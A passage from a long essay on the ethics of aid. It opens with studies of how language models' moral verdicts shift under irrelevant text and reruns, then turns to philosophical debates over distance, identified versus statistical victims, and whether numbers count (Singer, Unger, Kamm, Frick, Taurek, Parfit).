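The largest change was in Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, on clear-cut choices such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. With unpleasant passages added, it was on average more than 30 percentage points less likely to choose the action that follows ordinary moral rules. Pleasant and neutral passages also lowered this probability, so some of the drop came from adding any text at all.

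GPT-4.1, the only larger model that Shaw and colleagues tested, was steadier than the small ones. Its verdicts did not change significantly on everyday actions from the Norm Bank or on personal conflicts from Reddit. This is some reason to expect larger models to be steadier, but one model is weak evidence.

The finding suggests another explanation for the results of Experiment 5. Pleasant words such as "baby" and "home" may have made the models more generous without anything like a switch from calculation to feeling. But a general increase in generosity should have raised gifts to statistical victims too, and those hardly changed.

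Oh and Demberg found that older models often reversed their choices about self-driving cars when only the labels changed. The same models were accurate across different wordings in cases without a moral conflict. Their answers were least stable when the moral reasons conflicted. A choice between a known child and a larger group involves this kind of conflict.

Some verdicts vary even when the wording stays the same. In *Street-Level AI*, two small models ranked lists of 325 to 698 homeless households by vulnerability, and each model ranked each list twice. The correlation between a model's two rankings of the same list was at most 0.48 and in one case 0.03, where 1 would mean the same order both times. Each ranking was built from a random sample of about 40 percent of the possible pairs of households, so differences between samples may explain some of the disagreement. An applicant's place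 on such a list would still depend heavily on which run an agency used.

To isolate the effect of reflection, researchers would need a control instruction of the same length about something irrelevant, such as the layout of the answer. They could then show a model how much it gave to a named child and to famine victims, and ask whether it would change either amount, without mentioning bias or cost-effectiveness. If it usually made the amounts more equal, the original preference would look like an oversight. If it kept the preference across several wordings and gave a reason that it also applied to new cases, its judgments would at least be consistent, and showing that they were mistaken would require a moral argument.

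## Whether distance limits the duty to aid

Physical distance by itself made no detectable difference to people's judgments in Nagel and Waldmann's experiments, but some philosophers think it should. Others agree with Singer that distance has no moral importance, or think it only seems important because of something that usually comes with it. Philosophers who hold these different views often agree about whether someone must attempt a rescue but disagree about how much the rescuer must give up.

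### The sedan and the envelope

In *Living High and Letting Die*, Unger (1996) defended Singer's conclusion by comparing dozens of invented cases. In one, you are driving your vintage Mercedes, your only luxury, when you meet a trespasser who has cut his leg on barbed wire. He will lose the leg unless you drive him to a hospital, but his blood would ruin your leather seats, and repairs would cost more than $5,000. You drive away. In another, the children's charity UNICEF writes to ask for $100, which would save more than thirty children from an early death, and you throw the letter away. Most people think it was seriously wrong to leave the trespasser but not wrong at all to throw away the letter.

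The details seem to support the opposite judgment. Helping the trespasser costs more than fifty times as much and saves one leg, while the $100 saves more than thirty lives. The trespasser is also largely to blame for his injury, and the children are not to blame for theirs. (Unger assumed that saving a child costs about $3 and warned that this might be too low, but he thought nothing of moral importance depended on the exact price.)

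One obvious difference is that the trespasser is close by and the children are far away. Unger tested whether this matters by changing the distance in each case:

| Case | Where the victims are | What you could do | Usual judgment of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vintage Sedan | A few feet away | Drive the man to a hospital | Seriously wrong |
| CB Radios | Ten miles away, calling you on a car radio | Drive the man to a hospital | Seriously wrong |
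| Envelope | Overseas | Send UNICEF $100 | Not wrong |
| Bungalow Compound | Some just over the wall of your vacation compound in Haiti | Send UNICEF $100 | Not wrong |

People's judgments did not change with distance. Unger's explanation is that we judge a refusal harshly when the victim's need is conspicuous, meaning it attracts and holds our attention. He thinks few people would defend this on reflection. You should save a hundred strangers whose need is inconspicuous rather than ninety-nine whose need is conspicuous. And you should prefer a 91 percent chance of saving an inconspicuous stranger to a 90 percent chance of saving a conspicuous one.

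Unger gathered his evidence about what most people think informally, by asking students, colleagues and friends. His cases also don't rule out that distance matters. Ten miles is not far, so the radio case provides little evidence about victims on another continent. The man on the radio asks for help in his own voice, while we learn of the children's need from a printed appeal. Nearness could also strengthen a duty to rescue someone in an emergency, even if it gives us no duty to answer a letter from a charity.

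A duty can be strong by taking priority over other duties or by requiring a large sacrifice. Unger's choice between ninety-nine people and a hundred concerns only priority. Someone could agree that the hundred come first and still think that we must spend more of our own money on a conspicuous or nearby victim when there is no one else to save.

### Kamm's matched cases

Frances Kamm argued that nearness matters morally in a 2000 article, "Does Distance Matter Morally to the Duty to Rescue?", and in her book *Intricate Ethics*. Like Nagel and Waldmann, she compares cases that differ only in distance. Singer's pond and the famine in Bengal differ in distance, but also in how many people could help and in whether a single act ends the emergency. Either of these other differences could lead people to judge the two cases differently, or could hide an effect of distance.

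The lecture notes *Singer vs Kamm on Distance* quote a pair of cases from Kamm's book that avoids most of these problems. In *Near Alone*, you are visiting a foreign country and walk past a pond where many children are drowning. Nobody else sees them. You can save one child by putting the $500 in your pocket into a machine that activates rescue equipment, which is certain to scoop him out. In *Far Alone*, the children are drowning in a distant part of the country. Only you know about them, and you can again save one by putting your $500 into a machine. The cost, the certainty of success, the number of children and the lack of other helpers are the same in both cases. Kamm thinks you have a stronger duty in Near Alone.

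The two cases still differ in that you see the nearby children but only know about the distant ones. Kamm recognized that this makes the nearby need more conspicuous, so she considered versions in which both needs are conspicuous, as they would be if you could watch the distant children on live video. She concluded that we still feel a stronger obligation to the nearby children, and that nearness explains this. Unger would expect the difference to disappear once both needs were equally conspicuous.

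When Nagel and Waldmann gave people Kamm's cases, the results went against her explanation. *Singer vs Kamm on Distance* reports that people felt slightly more obligated in Near Alone, but this was because they learned of the suffering more directly. When the directness was the same, distance made no difference. Kamm uses the difference between our responses to the two cases as evidence that distance matters, and that evidence is much weaker if distance did not cause the difference. Distance could still be morally relevant, since people might fail to notice something that matters.

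### From a permission to a duty

Kamm argues from cases, but she thinks a moral principle also needs a theory that explains why the feature it relies on should matter. Her suggestion starts from a *prerogative*, a moral permission to give our own interests and projects more weight than they would have from an impartial point of view. For example, a woman is permitted to pay for piano lessons even if a stranger needs the money more.

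Someone who uses the permission to put her own concerns first is living from a perspective centered on herself. Kamm suggests that this perspective may also bring duties, including a duty to take care of what is associated with her, such as "the area near her means". According to the University of Southampton's *Charity Obligations*, the underlying thought is that nearby things seem more important from a human point of view. If morality lets us act from that point of view, we take on strong duties to people near us. Looking after what happens around us is therefore a little like a condition of the permission.

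This would explain how nearness could matter even though every child's life is equally valuable. But Kamm offers the link between the permission and the duty only as a possibility, and it is the weakest part of the argument. A perspective centered on a woman's own life would give special importance to her friends and her work, wherever they are. It is less clear why a stranger should count as associated with her just because he has fallen into a pond she is passing.

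Kamm's claim concerns only helping strangers. She does not think that distance weakens our duties to keep promises or avoid harming people. It would be just as wrong to poison a well on another continent as one next door. She also distinguishes between saying that nearness matters and saying that every additional mile matters. A child 3,000 miles away and a child 6,000 miles away could have equally strong claims to aid because both are far away.

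Distances other than the one between the helper and the stranger may also matter, as the example of the remote-controlled boat in Florida showed. In *The new problem of distance in morality*, Kamm (2004) argues that the usual statement of the problem overlooks the helper's distance from other things.

The philosopher Anna Hartford points out that if nearness strengthens the duty to help, as the usual view holds, the closest countries owe refugees the most, even if others are better able to help. The view also gives refugees a reason to make dangerous journeys, because their claims become stronger when they get close enough to a safe country. A defender of nearness could reply that governments should share responsibility according to their means, whatever individuals owe to a drowning child. But a refugee's need is the same before and after she crosses a border, so the defender has to explain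 why arriving gives her a stronger claim.

### A child on a screen

Suppose a woman in Lisbon tests software for controlling canal gates around the world. On a camera feed, she sees a child fall into a canal in Lima and drift toward an open gate. If she presses a button, the gate will close and the child will live. Nobody else is watching, and her job does not include looking out for accidents.

Everyone in this debate could agree that she must press the button, since doing so requires no sacrifice and even a weak duty would be enough. To test whether distance matters, we have to make the rescue expensive. Suppose that closing the gate will burn out its motor and the woman will have to pay for a new one. Must she pay as much to save this child as she would have to pay to save a child in a canal beside her office?

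Singer and Unger would say that she must pay $5,000 for the child in Lima if she would have to pay it for the child beside her office.

Kamm's answer depends on whether the woman's means include the gate or only the button. The child is thousands of miles from her but only a few feet from the gate. If the gate is included, her duty to take care of the area near her means could cover him. If it isn't, he is far away. Far Alone suggests that only the button is included, because the rescue equipment in that case is presumably next to the children, and Kamm still treats them as far away.

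If the woman owned the gate, Kamm's suggestion would give her a stronger duty to the child. This makes some sense, since we expect pool owners to take some responsibility for what happens in their pools. But her responsibility would come from owning the gate, so she would have it wherever she lived.

### A particular rescue or a general aim

Many philosophers who doubt that distance matters in itself still see a difference between the pond and a famine appeal. In *Distance, Determinacy and the Duty to Aid*, Igneski (2001) replied to Kamm that the important difference is how *determinate* the duty is, meaning how far the situation settles what the helper must do. The child in the pond needs you to do one thing now, while a famine appeal leaves open whom you should help, how and when.

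Igneski's view builds on a distinction from Immanuel Kant, who held that we must make other people's wellbeing one of our aims but have considerable freedom to choose how and when to act on it. If the duty always allowed this freedom, a man could walk past the pond and plan to help somebody else next week. Igneski's view rules this out because his general duty has become a duty to do a particular thing.

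Kamm's two cases are equally determinate, because in each many children are drowning, you can save only one, and there is only one way to do it. Igneski's view therefore suggests that your duty is equally strong in both. It also implies that the woman in Lisbon must do as much for the child in Lima as for a child outside her office, since her situation would be just as determinate in either case.

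It is harder to say what must be determinate. In one of Unger's cases, a ship has sunk and several hundred people are in the water. You could save a few in your boat, although nobody would ever know whether other boats would have reached them anyway. People still judge it seriously wrong to leave the boat in the dock. The duty to rescue therefore does not seem to require a particular victim whom you know you can save. But if a particular action is enough, "send $100 to this fund today" seems to qualify too.

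A defender of Igneski's view could say that the people in the water need help now, while the fund will still need money next month. Unger's answer compares children in poor countries to people tied up in rooms with time bombs, some set to explode tomorrow and others in a month. If you wait a month to give, you may save just as many children later, but you won't save the ones who needed this month's gift. A donor who gives once a year might still do as much good as one who gives monthly, so Unger's argument works best against someone who keeps putting off a gift and never makes up for it.

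Technology also raises a difficulty for this view. Suppose the woman in Lisbon has a thousand screens, each showing a child she could save for $500. Every rescue is determinate, but saving all the children would take everything she has. If she may choose which ones to save, it is because there are so many. A doctor who lives next to an overcrowded refugee camp would then have the same freedom, even though all her patients are nearby.

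### What belongs to the helper

The limits of the duty may instead come from what belongs to the helper. In *Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015), the philosopher Fiona Woollard argues that our bodies and possessions can truly belong to us only if morality forbids other people to use them as they like and does not require us to give them up whenever someone else needs them more. A woman's savings would hardly be hers if she had a duty to give them to any stranger who needed them more.

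This is a reason to limit how much anyone has to give, but it does not favor people nearby. If the woman in Lisbon may keep her last $5,000 when a child in Lima needs it, the same reason would let her keep it when the child is outside her office. Anyone who thinks she must spend it on the nearby child needs another reason. The idea of belonging can still explain part of our reaction to distance, because appeals from far away are endless and a duty to answer them all would leave us with very little of our own.

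### Relationships and nearby rescue

In *Beneficence, duty and distance*, Richard Miller (2004) separates the duty to rescue from the general duty to help people in need. He accepts a Principle of Nearby Rescue, which requires us to save people in imminent danger whom we encounter close by. He attributes this duty to a special responsiveness to urgent danger close at hand, and denies that it follows from a demanding general principle like Singer's.

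For other needs, Miller proposes a Principle of Sympathy, which requires us to care about need strongly enough that caring any more would put us at significant risk of a worse life. Slater (2021), in *Miller's Tale*, thinks this principle is inadequate but has the advantage of applying to our general disposition to help, not to every occasion on which we could. Singer's principle applies again after each gift, so a woman who has just given $100 must consider whether another $100 would save someone else. Under Miller's principle, she can turn down a particular appeal as long as she cares enough about people in need overall.

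Among the views that do not rely on distance alone, Miller's most clearly favors people nearby even when information and help travel instantly. If closing the gate costs nothing, the Principle of Sympathy alone requires the woman in Lisbon to press the button, because refusing would show that she hardly cared. If closing it costs $500 and she already gives generously, that principle may let her refuse, whereas the Principle of Nearby Rescue would require her to pay $500 to rescue a child outside her office.

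Suppose a woman in Lisbon is the only person who can save a child in Lima. Many people would find it hard to accept that she is allowed to watch the child die. One defense of a stronger duty to people nearby is that anyone in sudden danger has to rely on those around him, so everyone benefits from such a duty. That was a good reason when only people nearby could help, but it is less convincing when the only possible rescuer is far away.

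Relationships can also create duties, but they do not always favor people nearby. Miller suggests that relationships between rich people in developed countries and poor people in developing ones may require more than sympathy does. For example, a woman in New York who buys cheap clothes made in Bangladesh might owe more to a garment worker there than to a stranger in Canada.

The duty to rescue someone also does not seem to depend on a relationship with them. In another of Unger's cases, an American driving through Bolivia refuses to take an injured Bolivian to the hospital. Almost everyone Unger asked condemned the driver, although the two men were strangers from different countries.

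### Knowing, helping and being the only one

Distance may also have seemed important because it used to determine who knew about an emergency and who could help. For most of history, someone in Lisbon could not have heard about a drowning child in Lima until long after the child was dead. Singer allowed for differences in what people know and can do, but these give us no reason to favor people nearby when news and help can arrive immediately. On this view, someone in Lisbon owes the child in Lima as much as a child outside their office.

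In his dissertation *Reason for Rescue*, the philosopher Scott James defends a narrower duty based on *unique dependence*. On this view, someone has a special claim on you when you are the only person who can save him. The child at the pond depends on one passerby, while a hungry child overseas could get help from millions of donors. The child in Lima would also have this claim, despite the distance, because only the woman in Lisbon can save him.

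One of Unger's cases may count against James's view. An injured man calls for help by radio, and you and three other drivers hear him. The others are richer than you and closer to him, but they refuse to get involved, and so do you. Most people think you acted wrongly too, although any of the four could have saved him. James could reply that the man came to depend on you alone once the others had refused. But something similar is true of children overseas, because we know that other donors will not give enough to save them all. If other people's refusal is enough to make someone depend on you, the duty James describes may not be much narrower than Singer's.

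Nearness can still be a useful way to decide who should act. If twenty people see a child fall into a lake, they may all wait for someone else, and a rule that the closest person goes in would prevent this. Instant communication makes other rules possible, though some rule is still needed. For example, an alarm could go to whoever can respond fastest, even someone at a desk in another country.

### A weaker duty is still a duty

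These arguments concern how much a helper must give up, how much freedom she has to choose whom to help, and who should act first. None of them depends on the idea that a distant child's life is worth less, or implies that we have no duty to people far away. Suppose a woman must spend up to $5,000 to save a child in front of her, but only up to $500 to save one overseas. Her duty to the child overseas is weaker, but she still violates it if she refuses to spend $100 when that would save the child. Throwing away Unger's envelope could therefore be wrong even if Kamm is right about distance.

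The views differ more on what she must do when another envelope arrives the next day. Singer's principle requires her to keep giving until she would have to sacrifice something comparable to what the victims stand to lose. If helping is a general aim, or if Miller's Principle of Sympathy is correct, she can stop much earlier. But if she throws away every envelope and never helps distant strangers in any other way, she would struggle to show that she cares about people in need as much as either view requires.

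## Whether identified people have stronger claims and how numbers count

Someone who wants to help distant strangers can pay for one particular child's treatment, or for a program that slightly reduces the danger to thousands of people and will save a few of them, though no one will ever know which ones. Cohen, Daniels and Eyal (2015) write in *Identified Versus Statistical Lives* that the preference for known victims leads societies to put treatment ahead of prevention.

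Governments have faced this choice when deciding how to spend money on AIDS in Africa. The philosophers Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler argued in 2009 that statistical lives are worth as much as identified ones, so a limited budget should go where it saves the most people, which may mean prevention rather than treatment. Johann Frick examined their argument in *Treatment versus prevention in the fight against HIV/AIDS* and defended giving some priority to people who are already sick, partly because they are identified.

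### One certain death or a million small risks

Suppose a health ministry has money for one of two projects in a city of a million people. It can pay for an operation for Marta, who will certainly die without it, or it can buy filters to remove a contaminant from the water. The contaminant gives each resident a 1 in 50,000 chance of dying. The filters will prevent 20 deaths on average, so a ministry that wants to save as many people as possible should buy them.

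In the *contractualism* that T. M. Scanlon developed in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), by contrast, an act is right if we can justify it to every individual, using a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People can object to a principle only because of what it does to them personally, not because it makes the total outcome worse. The ministry should therefore compare people one at a time and satisfy whoever has the strongest complaint.

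Contractualism still needs a way to measure a complaint about a risk. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends *ex ante contractualism*, which measures complaints by what each person could expect from a policy before anyone knows the outcome. The strength of a complaint about a risk is the strength of the complaint about the harm itself multiplied by the probability of the harm. If the complaint against certain death counts as 1, Marta's complaint against the filters is 1, and each resident's complaint against the operation is 0.00002. A million of these would add up to 20, but contractualism does not allow adding them. Marta's complaint is 50,000 times as strong as anyone else's, so on this view the ministry should pay for her operation, even in a city of a hundred million.

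Frick's case for measuring complaints this way begins with choices for a single person. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) uses his example of a virus that will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralyzed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of full recovery and a 0.1 percent chance of dying. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralyzed leg 8 and death 0, the first vaccine has an expected value of 8 for each child and the second 9.99. Anyone choosing for one child would pick the second. The same reasoning applies to each of the others, so we can tell every child that we did what was best for them, although about a thousand will die.

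The rival view, *ex post contractualism*, compares the complaints people will have once the outcome is known. It rejects the second vaccine, because some children will almost certainly die, and a child who dies has a stronger complaint than one who loses the use of a leg. This looks far too cautious. Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that many contractualist principles are in fact forms of aggregation. She thinks the rest would rule out all action if we applied them to ordinary conduct, since almost everything people do puts somebody at some risk.

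### The residents who will die

Still, the residents who die from the water will lose just what Marta would lose. If the risks are independent, the chance that fewer than two residents would die without the filters is about 4 in 100 million, so the ministry can be practically certain that it is choosing between one death and several.

Frick replies that knowing that someone will die is different from knowing of a particular person that they will die. We know this only of Marta. If the choice were between her and one resident, nobody would let her die to reduce his risk by 1 in 50,000. Adding a second resident, or the rest of the city, does not strengthen the first one's complaint. Frick thinks that people who appeal to the near-certainty of a death are combining the risks of many residents into a complaint that none of them has.

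Rüger answers that combining small risks of death is harmless. Contractualists object to letting many headaches outweigh a death because nobody suffers all the headaches. When residents each face a small risk of death, however, having more residents makes it more likely that somebody will die, and that person would suffer the whole loss.

Frick accepts limits to his view. In a similar case of his, a mine owner can either rescue a trapped miner called Jones or make the mine safer for others. He concedes that ex ante contractualism "goes too far" if saving Jones would mean 20 expected deaths among a thousand other miners. He thinks we should let Jones die once the expected deaths reach some number, which could be more or less than 20, because a loss of life also matters apart from anyone's complaint. The ministry might then be right to buy the filters. Rüger wonders what the theory contributes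 if we can appeal to general welfare to correct it whenever we dislike its implications.

John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, describes a conflict between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. He thinks ex ante contractualism captures our intuitions in many such cases, but doubts that it can do so in all of them.

### When a lost file changes the answer

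A more serious problem is that the ex ante view can reverse its answer when only people's knowledge changes. Suppose Marta's hospital has lost the file linking the diagnosis to her, and not even she knows she is ill. The hospital can trace the patient in time only if the ministry commits its money to the operation. As far as anyone can tell, each resident has a one in a million chance of being the patient. The operation now reduces each person's risk of death by 1 in a million, while the filters reduce it by 1 in 50,000, which is 20 times as much. On the ex ante view, the ministry should therefore buy the filters. Yet Marta is just as ill as before and will still die without the operation.

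Rüger describes a starker case, in which a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes. He will shoot either at the one box that cannot stop a bullet, killing the hostage inside, or at the other 25, whose glass will crack and permanently disfigure the hostages inside. A hostage loses 10 units of wellbeing by dying and 0.5 by being disfigured. If we can see that a hostage called Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists agree that we should protect her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak one. Each can then expect a wellbeing of 9.62 if the villain shoots at that box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so on the ex ante view we should let the hostage in the weak box die.

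Each hostage weighs a 1/26 chance of losing 10 against a 25/26 chance of losing 0.5. Multiplying both sides by 26 gives 10 against 12.5, or one death against the total harm of 25 disfigurements. With fewer than 20 hostages behind the strong glass, the answer would be to protect the person in the weak box. So a theory meant to stop small harms from adding up to a death does add them up when nobody knows who will die. A defender can say that every hostage would have wanted this choice for herself. That is a real justification for the opaque case, but it is still hard to believe that Zeta's life should depend on whether we can see through the glass.

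The cost of finding out who is at risk can matter too. Żuradzki (2018), in *The normative significance of identifiability*, imagines a vaccine that fails in children with a rare gene. On Frick's view, we may use it if the test for the gene is extremely expensive, because we can then justify the risk to each child, but not if the test is simple and free. This at least stops an official from avoiding strong claims by refusing to test. But it also means that a cheaper test can change which vaccine is right without changing what either vaccine does. Tests often give only partial information. *Statistical vs. identified lives in benefit-cost analysis* points out that what we know about differences in people's risks determines how far their lives count as "statistical" or "identified".

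Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, also objects that ex ante views give moral weight to irrelevant facts about identity. His alternative counts both the harms people end up suffering and the risks they had to live with.

Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, defends the priority for known victims without multiplying harms by probabilities, arguing that only actual people can provide the reasons contractualism relies on. We know that somebody is in Marta's position but can only predict that somebody will be in the position of a resident killed by the water, so Marta's position takes priority. This seems a weak reason to let 20 people die when the prediction is almost certain. Zameska's distinction also seems to give Marta priority after the hospital loses her file, since somebody still has the disease. If so, the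 priority depends on the victim existing, whether or not we can say who she is.

### A particular victim and a photograph

Several different things can make a victim "statistical", and Żuradzki separates them:

| Kind of person | Who it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identified | Known before the choice | Marta, before the hospital loses her file |
| Identifiable later | Known only after the choice | A child who dies because a vaccine did not work |
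| Unidentifiable | A particular person, but nobody can find out which | A child with the rare gene whom a safer vaccine saved |
| Strictly statistical | No fact about which person it is | Someone saved by filters from an illness that would have struck at random |

He says he knows of no psychological experiment that distinguishes all these levels. The Habitat for Humanity letters came close to isolating one difference, because the charity had already picked a family but donors never learned which.

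The philosopher Caspar Hare thinks the last row of the table is morally special. In Żuradzki's version of one of Hare's cases, Alice and one of four other women will die unless you act, and you can save either Alice or whichever of the four is in danger. If there is no fact about which of the four would have died, helping them raises each woman's chance of survival from 75 to 100 percent. That is fairly good for each of the four, whereas saving Alice is very good for her. Hare proposes that we should concentrate good effects when other things are equal, which here means saving Alice.

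This gives some support for helping an identified person when the numbers are equal, but it does not show that Marta should come before 20 others. It also does not apply to a victim who is merely unknown to us. A hungry child in Malawi is a particular person with a particular need, even if the donor reads only a national total.

Daniels (2012), in *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims*, gives a different reason, that it is unfair for one person to carry a concentrated risk. Alice will certainly die without help, while each of the others has a 75 percent chance. But concern for distributing chances fairly can also favor people we cannot identify. Żuradzki changes the case so that five men will all die unless you act. You can save Anthony, or save one of the other four without knowing which. The second choice gives each of the four a 25 percent chance, which looks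 fairer than saving Anthony for certain and giving the rest no chance. Hare doubts that chances matter in this way, since a man who dies is hardly better off for having had a good chance of living.

None of these arguments about risk supports giving a child extra weight because of a photograph, which changes the donor's experience but not what the child stands to lose. The anonymous child in Kogut and Ritov's appeals faced the same certain death as the named one and so had an equally strong claim. A gift to Rokia, the girl from Mali, goes to one child, while a gift to a large famine fund gives each of millions a tiny chance of a meal. The ex ante view might count that difference, but a gift to an unnamed "child in file 4,417" would also go to one child. Żuradzki considers names and identity numbers meaningless as reasons to help one person before another.

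Michael Slote's defense of the preference for identified victims is the most likely to extend to photographs, because it depends on empathy rather than claims. Slote thinks acts are wrong when they show a lack of fully developed empathic concern. He also thinks such empathy is naturally stronger toward people whose danger is present and visible, so he concludes that we have a stronger duty to rescue trapped miners than to prevent future accidents.

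If a photograph arouses more of this empathy, Slote's argument might give the child in it a stronger claim on us, but it might equally weaken the claim of a child whose face appeals to us less. Slote needs some way to tell mature empathy from favoritism, and a moral reason for caring about the difference would probably be enough to settle whose claim is stronger without appealing to empathy. The evidence also supports him less than it once seemed to, because the large replication of Kogut and Ritov's experiment did not find that a photograph of one child caused more distress.

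### Taurek's coin

Frick's opponents say that the ministry should count the deaths, but some philosophers deny that numbers matter even when everyone will certainly die without help. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (Taurek, 1977), you own a drug that six people need to survive. David needs all of it, and each of the other five needs a fifth. Taurek thinks you have no duty to save the five. If you care equally about all six, he suggests flipping a coin, which gives everyone an even chance. He would also flip a coin to choose between saving fifty people and saving one.

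Taurek's first argument is that if David owned the drug, he could keep it for himself without wronging anyone. If the others told him that five deaths would be worse than one, he could reasonably ask for whom they would be worse. Taurek infers that if you own the drug, you may also give it to David because you like him. He argues that a duty to save the five would not disappear just because you preferred someone else, so you never had one.

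Taurek's second argument is that separate losses do not add up to a larger loss for anyone. Each of the five would lose his own life, and the deaths of the other four would not make his loss any larger. If a fire threatened six equally valuable objects, Taurek would save five of them rather than the sixth, because the five together are worth more to him. He says he cares about people differently, because he is concerned with what each of them stands to lose.

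Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, thinks the first argument rests on a misunderstanding of why David may save himself. David may do so because the life is his own, and a stranger who loses nothing either way does not have that excuse. Most people think a man may keep his own arm when he could save a stranger's life by giving it up. It doesn't follow that a third person, who could save either the life or the arm without losing anything, may choose the arm. Taurek accepts that the third person may, and most people will find this harder to believe than the duty Taurek set out to reject.

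Parfit also argues that suffering can be added up across people. One person who has fifty headaches suffers more than if they had one, and fifty people with one headache each together suffer about as much as that person, though no one feels the total. He rejects the idea that saving the larger group shows unequal concern: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." He grants that equal chances have some value, but not enough to justify letting five people die.

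### Counting people without adding up headaches

Contractualists want to agree with Parfit that we should save the larger group instead of David, without accepting that enough headaches could outweigh a death. Scanlon tried to do this with a *tie-breaking argument*. Suppose you can save David or two others, Priya and Tom. David's claim and Priya's are equally strong, so they balance. If you flip a coin, you treat the case as you would if Tom were not there. He can complain on his own behalf that his life has made no difference to your decision. Scanlon concludes that Tom's claim should break the tie.

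Tom's claim is no stronger than David's, so it decides the matter only if we have already counted Priya's. That looks like weighing two claims together, and Otsuka notes in *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number* that Scanlon's theory rules out appeals to the combined claims of different people. In *Aggregation and two moral methods*, Kamm (2005) examines what balancing and tie-breaking could mean in arguments like this one. According to Zhang (2024), in *Individualist theories and interpersonal aggregation*, Scanlon's argument has not persuaded critics, and philosophers who reject full aggregation still do not agree on why numbers count.

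*Limited aggregation* is the view that claims can be added together only in some cases. The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve proposes that we add claims only if they are strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. His test is whether someone could reasonably choose to avoid the smaller loss herself rather than save a stranger from the larger one. A woman may refuse to give up the use of her legs to save a stranger's life, so enough cases of paralysis can outweigh a death. But she must put up with a headache to save that life, so no number of headaches can outweigh a death.

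Marta's case is hard for this view. Few of us think a person may refuse to run a 1 in 50,000 risk to save a stranger's life. If each resident's claim is only as strong as that risk, it does not count against Marta's, however many residents there are. If we look instead at the deaths that will probably follow, there are about 20 claims as strong as hers. The philosopher Tomi Francis argues that we should sometimes protect many people from a small risk of serious harm rather than protect a few who are certain to suffer the same harm. He thinks the ex ante view gives identified victims far too much priority, but he also thinks the usual ex post view does not respect the separateness of persons.

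### One child or eight

These disputes leave no room for giving less to eight children than to one. Kogut and Ritov's students did this when they could see the children's faces, although the drug would save all eight for the same price as one. Suppose a donor has to choose between one child and eight others who face the same death:

| View | What the donor should do |
|---|---|
| Full aggregation | Save the eight |
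| Limited aggregation | Save the eight, because equal losses always count |
| Scanlon's tie-breaker | Save the eight |
| Taurek | Flip a coin, or follow a personal preference |

Even Taurek holds only that more victims give us no additional reason to help. On his view, a donor who would give $10 to save one child need not give $15 when another appeal includes seven more, but the additional children don't give her a reason to drop to $6 either. To justify giving less, she would have to treat them as a reason against helping.

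If the single child is one of the eight, we can justify saving all eight without adding anything up. Saving them for the same price is better for seven children and worse for none, so nobody could object to it.

Taurek's view may still allow a donor to choose the single child because his photograph moved her. The money is hers, and Taurek lets people act on personal preferences when they violate nobody's rights. This would permit her choice without giving the child a stronger claim. Parfit would not easily grant even that permission. He thinks we may save someone we love before five strangers because losing that person would be terrible for us, but a donor loses very little if a child she has seen once in a brochure dies.

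The permission would not extend to officials. Taurek discusses a Coast Guard captain who must decide which end of an island to evacuate first after volcanic eruptions endanger people at both ends. The captain may not go first to the end where his friends live, because the ship belongs to all the islanders and he owes each of them a justification. Taurek even accepts that the captain may have a duty to go to the larger group, if the islanders would have agreed to this policy before they knew where they would be.

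### When a flat gift is enough

A donor can give the same amount to large and small disasters without doubting that numbers count. She may believe both that a thousand deaths are a hundred times as bad as ten and that there is a limit to what she has to give up. Suppose a nurse thinks she owes $300 a year to people in desperate need. If a famine doubles in size, she can think it is twice as bad and still think she owes $300, because her income hasn't changed.

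People often describe such an amount as a fair share. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer considers the argument that if everyone in his position gave £5, the refugees in Bengal would have enough, so he need give no more than £5. He replies that he knows not everyone will give £5. Liam Murphy later argued instead that other people's failure to give does not increase what each of us has to sacrifice. Murphy's view is hard to accept in the pond case. If two children are drowning and another bystander walks away, it would be monstrous to pull out one child and leave the second as the other bystander's share.

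A person's fair share rises with the total aid needed if the number of donors stays the same. If an earthquake requires $50 million in aid and ten million people can afford to help, each share is $5. If a worse one requires $500 million, each share is $50. Justifying a gift that stays the same regardless of need therefore also requires a fixed limit on sacrifice, such as a percentage of income or the limit in Miller's Principle of Sympathy.

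Contractualism does not easily provide that limit. In the discussion of *If contractualism then AMF*, a post about which charities contractualists should support, one commenter argues that contractualism, taken literally, is even more demanding than utilitarianism. Utilitarians can at least permit simple pleasures that cost very little. But if we must always satisfy the strongest claim, we can't buy even a cheap cup of coffee while someone's life is at stake. Defenders of a limit have to argue that a giver's complaint about losing control of her whole life can be strong too.

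Even if the nurse has good reason to stop at $300, it doesn't make sense to ignore numbers when the same sum could save more people. Suppose $300 would cover the last part of the cost of either a vaccine shipment that protects ten children or one that protects a thousand. She can choose the larger shipment without exceeding her limit, and unless Taurek is right, she should. The same is true of a donor who has set aside $20 and can use it to save either one child or eight.

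A limit on how much people must give also does not excuse someone who has not reached it. If the nurse gives $5 to every appeal and her gifts total $40 a year, she cannot explain giving the same amount each time by saying that she has already done her part, and she may instead be giving whatever feels polite.

People offered about $80 for nets to save birds, whether the nets would save 2,000 or 200,000. If they were naming what they thought they should contribute to a good cause, their answers are poor evidence of what the nets were worth. An official who used those answers to decide which ponds to cover would be mistaking a limit on household spending for the value of the birds. An official dividing a relief budget also could not appeal to a personal limit on giving, because the money is not hers and she will spend all of it either way.

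## What weight learned judgments about aid deserve

Philosophers often treat judgments about particular cases as evidence for or against a moral theory. *Is It Reasonable to Rely on Intuition in Ethics* (2015) points out that even Singer, in his argument for famine relief, supports his general principle with the judgment that a man ought to save a drowning child. If such judgments are good evidence, a model that has learned from millions of them could help people decide who should get aid. *Debunking arguments* are meant to show that some of these judgments are not evidence at all, because they depend on something with no moral importance.

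### Judgments that depend on the wrong thing

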